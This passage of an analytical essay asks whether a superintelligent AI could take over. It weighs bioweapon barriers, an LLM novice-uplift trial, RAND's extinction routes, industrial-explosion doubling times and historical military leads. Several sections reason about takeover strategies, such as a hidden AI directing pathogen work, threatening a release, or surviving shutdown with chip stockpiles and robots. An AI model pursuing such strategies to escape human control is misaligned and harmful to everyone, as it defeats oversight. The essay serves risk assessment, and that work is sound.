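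She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have habits of hand and eye that they may not notice. Teams have shared knowledge that no single member holds, and much of it is lost when the team breaks up. Organisations also have ways of working that help or hinder learning. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found the same obstacles in South Africa's programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that turned to terrorism. Secrecy made these obstacles worse, because people who cannot talk freely have trouble learning from one another.

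Former weapons scientists can underestimate how hard it is to make a biological weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley asked one from the Soviet programme whether terrorists could do it, and he said that of course they could. When she asked him to go through the stages one at a time, he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know at each stage, and he concluded that it was not so simple.

This record is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Governments kept the programmes secret, so much of the evidence is missing. Cross and Carus also think that most states lost interest because the weapons had little military use, and that some programmes began without a clear military purpose because an influential scientist pushed for them. We can't learn much about what a determined effort could do from a half-hearted one with 80 staff.

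A superintelligence would easily overcome some of these obstacles. Its copies could share everything they learned and would not forget it when they moved to other work. Other obstacles would remain, because a person or a robot would still have to handle the materials, and the AI could correct only the mistakes it could detect. An AI in hiding would also have a version of the secrecy problem, since a helper who doesn't know what the work is for, like the one in *AGI Ruin*, is badly placed to notice when it has gone wrong.

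Some researchers think people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that AI models can put much of the necessary know-how into words, and that safety assessments that assume otherwise create a false sense of security. They conclude that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user. Their evidence comes from past cases and conversations with the models, so it bears much more on the quality of the advice than on whether a beginner could carry it out.

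### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether beginners could use such advice. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

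The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI on a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

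Because of this, Hong and colleagues also ran a post-hoc analysis that combined the evidence from all five tasks. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight because the analysis was not planned in advance.

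The trial partly supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People with AI also became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them. But many more people than expected learned to grow cells in a dish, even without AI. Experts had thought this would be difficult without a mentor.

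None of this is strong evidence about a superintelligence. The trial measured how much a chatbot from mid-2025 added to what a beginner could find online. The models often gave wrong answers on one task, and the beginners could not always tell. A far better system would make fewer mistakes and might notice what its user had forgotten to ask. It could also hire trained people, or direct robots and professional staff as GPT-5 did in Ginkgo's laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

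The trial was also easier than reality in some ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, had nothing to hide and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A hostile AI would be more capable than those chatbots, but it would face problems that the trial left out.

### Designs and working organisms

A superintelligence might design new pathogens instead of copying natural ones. In March 2025, a committee of the US National Academies judged that no AI tool could then design a completely new virus. The committee also knew of no dataset that could train such a tool, and it considered physical production a significant barrier (Fuller 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). Six months later, researchers in California reported that 16 of 302 AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria had worked in the laboratory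 (Science News, *AI generated its first working genome*; The Decoder).

The two findings are compatible, because the committee was concerned with viruses that could cause epidemics. But the second is a reason to expect judgements about what AI cannot design to go out of date quickly. It is weaker evidence that AI can get a design right the first time, since about 95% of the designs failed and the researchers had to test them to find out which. The committee's report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025), concludes that AI design does not remove the need for experiments.

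### RAND's three routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study how much damage an AI could do if it overcame these obstacles. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet.

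Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, reports no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not kill everyone directly because people are too numerous and too scattered. Burning the places with the most fuel would still put less ash into the air than the impact that ended the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

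The pathogen route was harder to dismiss. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. That figure of 800,000 assumes that everybody catches the disease, but some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger. To cause extinction, the AI would have to find those communities and kill them some other way.

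Deliberate heating came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Industry can already make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide does, and Vermeer and his colleagues think that enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They were unsure what AI would contribute to such a plan. The plan is hardly a shortcut, because it would require chemical manufacturing on an enormous scale, hidden from international monitoring.

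Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to finish, and the ability to keep running with nobody left to maintain it. They consider it plausible that somebody will eventually build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

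Critics soon objected that extinction is the wrong test, because an AI could take control without killing everybody, as conquerors usually do. They cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. Once an AI was in charge, they argued, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction. They also saw no reason why a superintelligence should limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of.

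The objection is right about takeover, which Vermeer's team did not set out to study, so their result shouldn't reassure anyone who fears losing control. But the bombing of Rotterdam forced a surrender because a German army was already in the country, winning, and ready to govern it. A small number of deaths can force a surrender when the victims believe the attacker can keep killing and they can't prevent it. An AI running on rented computers would first have to get into that position.

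### Killing people and holding power

History suggests that biological weapons are a poor way to gain power. Cross and Carus know of only one large-scale use in war, by Japan against China during the Second World War. They think states neglected biological weapons mainly because the weapons had little military or strategic value, and they expect that COVID's uncontrolled spread has put governments off further. A government can't easily direct an epidemic at an enemy and keep it away from its own people.

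An AI that caused a very deadly pandemic before it had its own working economy might destroy itself. It couldn't catch the disease, so it would have less reason than a government to fear one. But today's AI systems run on infrastructure that people maintain, and Vermeer and his colleagues expect that infrastructure to fail if enough people die. The pandemic would still be a catastrophe for humanity, and an AI that did not care about its own survival might not be deterred. Most accounts of takeover, however, assume an AI that wants to go on pursuing its goals afterwards.

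A less deadly epidemic, like Sable's in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, might avoid this problem. But the AI would lose much of the advantage of using a pathogen, because it would now have to be precise. It would have to weaken people enough to make them dependent on it without stopping the industries that keep it running, and it could not rehearse this. The course of an epidemic also depends on how millions of people react, so the AI would have to manage the consequences as they happened.

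Threatening to release a disease would not require anyone to die, but the AI would have to reveal itself, and people could respond by shutting down the computers it ran on. They might also doubt the threat if carrying it out would cut off the AI's own electricity. The threat would be much more credible from an AI with its own robots and power stations, but those would take time to build.

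## How fast could an automated industry grow?

An AI building its own robots and power stations could use the first robots to help build the next ones. If factories ran without people and made every part of further factories, their output would compound. Writers on AI call this an industrial explosion. It would require no new physics or secret weapon, and a government could attempt it as easily as a hostile AI. Its speed can be measured by how long output takes to double, which for today's world economy is more than twenty years.

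### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of an automated industry into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching them through phone cameras and telling them how to do each job better. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories build more factories without human help. The third stage is nanotechnology, which may never become practical.

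Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from bringing average workers closer to the best ones, three from running every firm as well as the top firms, and two from moving office workers into manual jobs. The factors may overlap, since workers in well-run firms look productive partly because of how the firm is run. Equipment would also run short, because even with very good advice, a factory that already works two shifts a day can add only one more.

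For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its capital is worth. (The note gives these figures in billions, which must be a slip, since manufacturing is about a tenth of a roughly $26 trillion economy, but the ratio is the same.) They then assume that superhuman management would make factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the estimate to a year or less.

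The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the normal pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. But doubling the industry in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost. Allowing for this lengthens the doubling time to one to two years, and cheap AI labour in the factories shortens it again to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first. They give the answer as about a year in the main text but as "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

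Both methods compare sums of money, which hides some of the problem. Much of what American factories make is food, medicine and petrol, which can't be turned into more factories. Factories also depend on mines, railways and power stations, which are not part of manufacturing's own capital.

### What the input-output tables add

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, follows the whole supply chain in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining goes into aluminium. Other tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), used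 it in 1945 to forecast America's steel needs for 1950. His forecast was only a couple of percentage points off.

To see how such tables lead to a growth rate, suppose an economy has only machine shops and steel mills. Making one machine a year takes half a machine in a shop, and making the steel for it takes one more in a mill. Each new machine a year therefore needs 1.5 existing machines. If all the new machines go back into production, the stock grows at a rate of 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67 a year, and doubles in about 12 months. This is the fastest the economy can grow, and it requires two machines in the mills for every one in the shops. An economy with nearly all its machines in the shops would run short of steel and have to build mills first.

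The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum for any number of industries. *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* (Vienneau, 2014) points out that the maximum stays finite even if wages are zero, because robots still need parts and the parts need machines. Binder did the calculation for 398 industries, assuming that robots and computers replace all workers but that production methods otherwise stay the same. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months, with each row adding an obstacle to those above it.

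| Included in the calculation | Plants as busy as today | Plants staffed round the clock | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consuming part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots have little effect on the growth rate Binder calculates, which is limited mainly by the buildings, metals and machine tools needed to produce more of the same goods. In his fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%, while construction is nearly 20% and machinery 17%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time at today's level of use rises from 15 months to about 25.

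Energy is a bigger difficulty. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. He estimates that an all-electric economy would double in about 17 months with nuclear power or 18 with solar panels, not counting construction delays and consumption. His solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a reader who objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply.

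Automated industry could grow faster by choosing different production methods. Since 1947, American industry has saved labour by using more machinery per unit of output, which is a bad trade when labour is nearly free. A 1947 steel mill that needs fifty workers but fewer machines would then be better than a modern one that needs five workers and many more machines. Binder calculates doubling times of four to eight months for an industry that mixes old and new methods, drops offices and canteens, and builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He is less sure of these figures because he can't tell from his tables whether a 1947 product would be good enough for a modern factory.

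### The slow first doubling

Today's economy has too few machine shops and too little heavy industry to grow at these rates. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output, compared with the 17% that Binder's fastest-growing economy needs. His second essay models the transition, holding consumption at today's level. In his model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take much longer because they are already large and power stations need a lot of equipment.

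If all plants ran round the clock, utilities would double in 2.4 years. With construction delays and ordinary saving, Binder puts the doubling time at four to five years. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 more, because by then the economy has built the industries it lacked. Converting existing buildings would save a few months at most, because most of them are homes or are already used for things people need.

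The number of robots would grow faster than the economy as a whole. In Binder's model it passes 20 million after about four years and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Early growth would draw on existing industries, since a small share of the world's steel and motors would be enough to make millions of robots. Once robots were a large share of all production, their number could grow no faster than the mines and power stations that supply them.

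### What ten doublings take

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so an industry that doubled every year would grow that much in about ten years. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but it would give people much longer to respond than the scenario in *AGI Ruin* does.

Each doubling of an automated industry may take less time than the last as production becomes cheaper. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time total output doubles. In estimates collected by Davidson and Hadshar, halving the cost takes about three doublings for the economy as a whole, between one and ten in most industries, and only a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

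| How the doubling time changes | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Four years, then two, then one year each | 14 |
| Stays at one year | 10 |
| Starts at one year and halves after every five doublings | 7.5 |
| Starts at one year and halves after every three doublings | 5.4 |
| Starts at one year and halves after every doubling | 2 |

The first row follows Binder's slow start. In the last three rows, the first four doublings take more than half the time, and during them an industry that started small would still be much smaller than the one people owned.

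A commenter on Forethought's note argued that a superintelligence should move along these curves faster because it would learn more from each robot it made. One of the note's two writers replied that this would give a single large jump, after which costs would fall at the same pace as before. For example, an AI that learned ten times as much per robot would reach with 10 billion robots what people would reach with 100 billion. The writer also agreed that human-run industries might eventually stop improving at a point where a superintelligence could continue.

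### Fruit flies and solar panels

Davidson and Hadshar used biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. Some bacteria double within hours, but organisms that simple may be unable to build anything complicated, so the two researchers looked at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, and called this an upper bound on the speed.

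A commenter asked why anyone should assume evolution found the fastest design, since no one thinks the cheetah limits how fast vehicles can go. The writer who answered admitted that "upper bound" was the wrong term. The true limit on growth could be higher, because engineers may do better than evolution, or lower, because fruit flies may not be able to rebuild an economy.

Another commenter thought the comparison was too favorable to machines. Flies and rats eat food whose molecules are nearly ready to use, while an industry has to extract metals from ore, which takes on the order of a hundred times as much energy per kilogram. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in a few days using sunlight, but it takes its materials from air and water. These examples suggest that soft things made mainly of carbon and water can copy themselves quickly, but they are weak evidence that steel machines could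 do the same.

Energy sets a firmer limit on growth with present technology. According to figures cited in the same discussion, a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used in making it. If all its output went into making more panels, leaving no energy for the factories, the stock would double in about 0.69 times that period, or roughly eight months to three years. Better panels would shorten the doubling time, but an AI would have to develop them first.

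### Delays and queues

Binder says Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, while MacAskill and Moorhouse say ten months. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. They say new factories usually take 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Chip plants take longer. The Taiwanese company TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. Standard machine tools arrive in weeks, but specialised ones can take over a year, and American buyers have recently waited two years or more for large power transformers.

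A long delay does not stop an industry from doubling quickly. Suppose its stock would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year if new equipment could be used at once, which is Binder's figure for round-the-clock plants. If all equipment takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

g = 0.79 × e^(−gτ)

With a two-year delay, the growth rate g is about 0.37 a year, so the doubling time rises from under 11 months to about 22. That is still shorter than the delay, because builders start the next factories before finishing the last. One of Forethought's writers made the same point about mines. If a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, miners have to start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. The commenter who raised the problem also pointed out that finding and assessing a deposit normally takes over a decade, and those steps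 are harder to overlap unless geologists already know of enough deposits.

Binder leaves the long waits for transformers and turbines out of his model because he thinks they reflect queues of orders, and the machines take much less time to make. This is reasonable for an economy that has been growing for years and has expanded its transformer factories. In the first year or two, buyers would still have to wait, though an AI with enough money could pay to move up the queue.

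Chips are the most disputed bottleneck. A reader of the first essay thought it quite plausible that advanced chip production would hold growth back, perhaps from about the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could build extra chip plants to make up for the delay, but he said he hadn't looked into the question in detail. Chips are a bigger problem than their small share of capital implies, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest features on chips.

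### Humanoid robots in 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The largest maker is the Chinese company Unitree. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), Elon Musk predicted that thousands of Tesla's Optimus robots would be working in its factories by the end of 2025. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first Optimus production lines and had not disclosed any verified robots from them. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, a newsletter article, describes a line in the Chinese city of Foshan that assembles a humanoid robot every half hour, with a target of 10,000 a year.

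The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 assembly plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

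Wartime production shows how much faster industry can grow when governments want it to. The report finds that growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold in the Second World War, a doubling time of about eight months. Growth in tank production reached 4.5-fold a year. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, and Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, begun in 1941, didn't reach its target of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Output also started low, so the growth could not have continued for long.

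### The robots in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes much faster growth than any of this. In it, superintelligences run special economic zones where human volunteers build the first robot factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million new robots a month. That is 12 million a year, about 750 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

Denain and Rivière start from a similar point, a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and might reach 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The scenario exceeds their plausible range for 2030 two years early. Their estimates assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, so they can't rule the scenario out. A superintelligence could design the new plants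 with fewer mistakes and run them better, but it would still need the reducers and somewhere to make them.

A commenter who shared the scenario's general view read Forethought's note as implying growth perhaps two to four times slower than in the scenario. The writer who replied thought the two views were not far apart. The difference matters more for politics than for the final result, because an industry that doubles every year overtakes everything else within about a decade, while growth in the first few years determines how much warning people get.

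### Objections and replies

Most economists expect much less growth than any of these writers. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" will limit explosive growth. As in Amdahl's law, the tasks that machines can't do well hold back the rest. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. The two results are compatible because full automation would leave no weak links.

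Binder's answer to weak links is that people could move to the tasks that aren't yet automated. If people still have to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more people. Engineers could work on automating the last task during that growth, which amounts to a little over four doublings. He also argues that many tasks that resist automation, such as babysitting, have nothing to do with making machines. His argument is weaker if the remaining task takes rare skills, like repairing ASML's machines, and it fails for an AI that people refuse to help.

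The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts assume constant returns, so that each extra machine adds as much output as the last. Normally each would add less, because there would be too few workers to run them all. That shortage disappears if machines can make the workers too, but land, ores and energy could still run short. Binder tested part of this by assuming that all mining, including oil and gas, needed ten times as much equipment. The growth rate fell from 0.79 to 0.32 a year, a doubling time of just over two years.

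Readers also asked who would buy all these goods. Factories that build more factories don't depend on consumer demand, and governments in an arms race would keep buying weapons, but ordinary owners might prefer to spend more of the proceeds and reinvest less. Only about a fifth of output is reinvested today. One of Forethought's writers acknowledged that if that share stayed the same, each doubling would take about five times as long as the note suggests.

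Governments might forbid fully automated industry. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but thinks a lasting ban is very unlikely, because any country that allowed the robots would become far richer within a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also think a lasting ban would take lasting global coordination, which might be infeasible. But governments have kept nuclear weapons out of most countries for decades, including many that could have built them. Grilo (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, complains that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That criticism is fair, since an input-output table contains no information about whether people will allow an industrial explosion.

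### How large would a self-sufficient industry have to be?

An AI that wanted to survive without people would need an industry that could replace everything it ran on. Binder's model can't be used to estimate how small that industry could be, because it assumes that a steelworks making half as much steel can be half as large. Real plants have minimum sizes. A leading chip plant costs more than $10 billion and relies on thousands of suppliers, even if its owner wants only a few chips. Engineers have designed self-copying factories for the Moon and asteroids, but one of Forethought's commenters says the designs he cited largely leave out electronics. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the minimum. If it includes modern chips, the AI would probably need hundreds of thousands of robots or more, a number Binder's model reaches within a few years of full automation.

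However, the AI might not need to make chips for a long time. Suppose it had a million AI chips, needed 100,000 working chips, and lost 10% of its stock each year to breakdowns. It would have enough chips for about 22 years, because 0.9²² is roughly 0.1. By Binder's figures, 100,000 chips would draw about 150 megawatts, which a modest power station could supply. The central estimate, which is very uncertain, is that they could do as much thinking as more than a million office workers.

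It would then need robots that could replace servers and maintain a power station, along with spare parts for the servers, the station and the robots. A few thousand good robots might be enough. RAND's researchers listed the ability to keep running without human maintenance as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction. With a stockpile, that ability is easier to acquire than a whole economy.

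Today's robots are not close to doing such work unaided. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that even the most successful makers had deployed only a handful of humanoids, in carefully controlled pilot projects. An AI relying on its stockpile also could not expand, and it would have to protect its power station from anyone left who wanted to switch it off.

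## Would better technology bring military victory?

An AI with its own power station and robots would still have to stop people from bombing them, and a government whose factories doubled every year would still have to beat its rivals' armed forces. Both would be counting on better weapons, or more of them, to win. A lead in technology has sometimes settled a war within days, but rich countries with far better weapons have also lost to poor ones.

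### The claim that a short lead is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had at best about equal numbers, although attackers normally need three to five times as many troops to dislodge a defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

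He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, two or three years would bring 20 or 30 years of progress. He thinks even a few months' lead might be enough if the leader could shut down its rival's forces by hacking. He admits that nobody knows how much friction would slow this down, but doubts that it would protect armies without superintelligence for more than a few years.

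This arithmetic counts inventions, but the coalition fought the 1991 Gulf War with equipment its troops had used for years. The Abrams tank entered service in 1980 and the first stealth aircraft in 1983. A country that had only designs for the next generation of tanks would have had to fight with its old ones.

A side with better weapons also faces obstacles that have little to do with the quality of the enemy's weapons. An enemy with nuclear weapons can destroy the attacker's cities even while losing the war. A large enemy can absorb heavy losses, a distant one is hard to reach, and most enemies change their methods after their first defeats. In 1991, Iraq had a large army but no nuclear weapons, and it fought in open desert near the Saudi border. The coalition spent more than five months safely unloading troops and supplies in Saudi Arabia, then bombed Iraqi positions for 38 days before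 the 100-hour ground war began.

### Skill and technology in the Gulf War

In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) argues that the coalition's large advantages in skill and technology multiplied each other's effects in the 1991 Gulf War. He rejects both the usual explanation for the result, which credits the coalition's advanced weapons alone, and its main rival, which blames Iraq's low morale, poor training or lack of numbers.

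One of Biddle's main cases is the battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard and destroyed most of it with almost no losses. The Americans had thermal sights, which let them see Iraqi tanks before the Iraqis could see them. But the Iraqis had made basic mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and the piles did little to stop shells and showed gunners where to aim. They had also posted nobody far enough forward to warn of an attack. In simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided such mistakes or if the Americans lacked their best equipment. Biddle also points out that US Marines with much older tanks suffered few losses elsewhere in the war.

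The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) says that the Chinese military mostly took lessons about technology from the war and paid less attention to training.

If Biddle is right, an AI-made lead in weapons would bring a result like that of the 1991 Gulf War only against an enemy who fought badly. A competent army can spread out, hide and dig in, which makes accurate weapons less useful. However, a superintelligence might also supply skill. It could plan operations, spot the enemy's mistakes within seconds and coach each crew through its headset, so a country with a lead in AI might gain both advantages Biddle describes, better weapons and greater skill. The country would still need soldiers or machines that could carry out the plan.

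### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best precedent for a decisive weapon that came out of new science. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, six years and eight months later. The US Army ran the project for only the last three of those years.

Physicists got a long way with theory. Within weeks of the discovery of fission, they understood that a splitting uranium atom might release neutrons that would split others. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb was possible if the rare isotope uranium-235 could be separated out. They estimated that about a pound of it would sustain an explosive chain reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 110 pounds (50 kilograms), which physicists learned only by measuring how neutrons behave in uranium.

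The Hiroshima bomb supports the view that a weapon can be designed to work the first time. It fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers were so sure of the design that they never tested a complete bomb before using one. But they had measured the properties of the uranium very carefully.

In 1944, however, physicists found that reactor-made plutonium gave off so many stray neutrons that a gun-type bomb would blow itself apart before most of the material reacted. They had to squeeze a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives instead, which took thousands of trial explosions and a full test in New Mexico in July 1945. The first large reactor for making plutonium also shut down soon after it started, because one of its waste products absorbed neutrons. Engineers fixed this by adding fuel, which they could do only because they had cautiously built the reactor with room for more.

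A superintelligence might have avoided some of these surprises, but it would not have saved most of the money. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took about 4% of the project's nearly $2 billion budget. Most of the rest paid for huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made the uranium and plutonium. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine this history running ten times faster, with about 200 days between the discovery of fission and the first test. At that speed, engineers would have had to build the first large plutonium reactor in about five weeks instead of a year.

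The bomb also shows the limits of a lead after a country has the weapon. American bombers could reach Hiroshima because the United States had already destroyed most of Japan's navy and air force and captured islands within range. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for the next four years, but it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that year. In 1949, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, which it had built with help from spies.

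### Cortés and Pizarro

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, argues that small groups can take over much larger societies with a modest lead in technology, plus experience and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI might not need vastly superior weapons to take over.

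Critics reply that the Spaniards had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés. In June 1520, before disease had reached the capital, the Aztecs drove him out and killed more than half of his men. Smallpox then killed much of the city's population, including the new emperor, before Cortés returned to besiege it. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor and so set off the civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived.

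Kokotajlo accepts that disease mattered in the Americas but notes that the Portuguese had no such help in Asia. But Albuquerque took ports and did not try to rule India. Kokotajlo also counts winning allies as part of the conquerors' skill, which seems fair, since Cortés had to find the Aztecs' enemies and bargain with them. A superintelligence could probably do this better than he did. The conquests are weaker evidence about new technology, because the conquerors brought finished steel, guns and ships and could get more from Spain and its colonies, while an AI that starts with only computing power has no such supply.

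### How long an advantage lasts

Iraq had only weeks to adapt, but both sides in the war in Ukraine have had years, and an advantage there can disappear quickly. Daniel Patt, a defence researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had learned to jam the signal, the rate had fallen to 6%.

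Small drones have followed the same pattern. Ukraine bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, and its officials talked of seven million or more for 2026. Manufacturers usually have to change the drones' radios or software every few weeks or months because the other side learns to jam them. Both armies now also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which cannot be jammed, and hang nets over roads to catch drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, estimated in early 2025 that drones caused 60–70% of Russia's equipment losses, although 60–80% of the small attack drones failed to reach a target.

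A superintelligence could go through such cycles much faster than people do. If its engineers could change a drone's software in an hour, the enemy might always be defending against an outdated version. But hardware takes longer to change, and the AI would learn which countermeasure the enemy had chosen only when its drones started to fail. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, similarly calls the first mover's advantage in AI hacking significant but perishable.

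Complicated weapons are much slower to make than drones. Lockheed Martin, which makes the most advanced interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system, delivered 620 of them in 2025. In January 2026 it signed a seven-year agreement with the US government to raise output to 2,000 a year. THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, are even scarcer. American forces fired at least 100 in twelve days while defending Israel in June 2025. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, the military expected no new deliveries between the summer of 2023 and April 2027.

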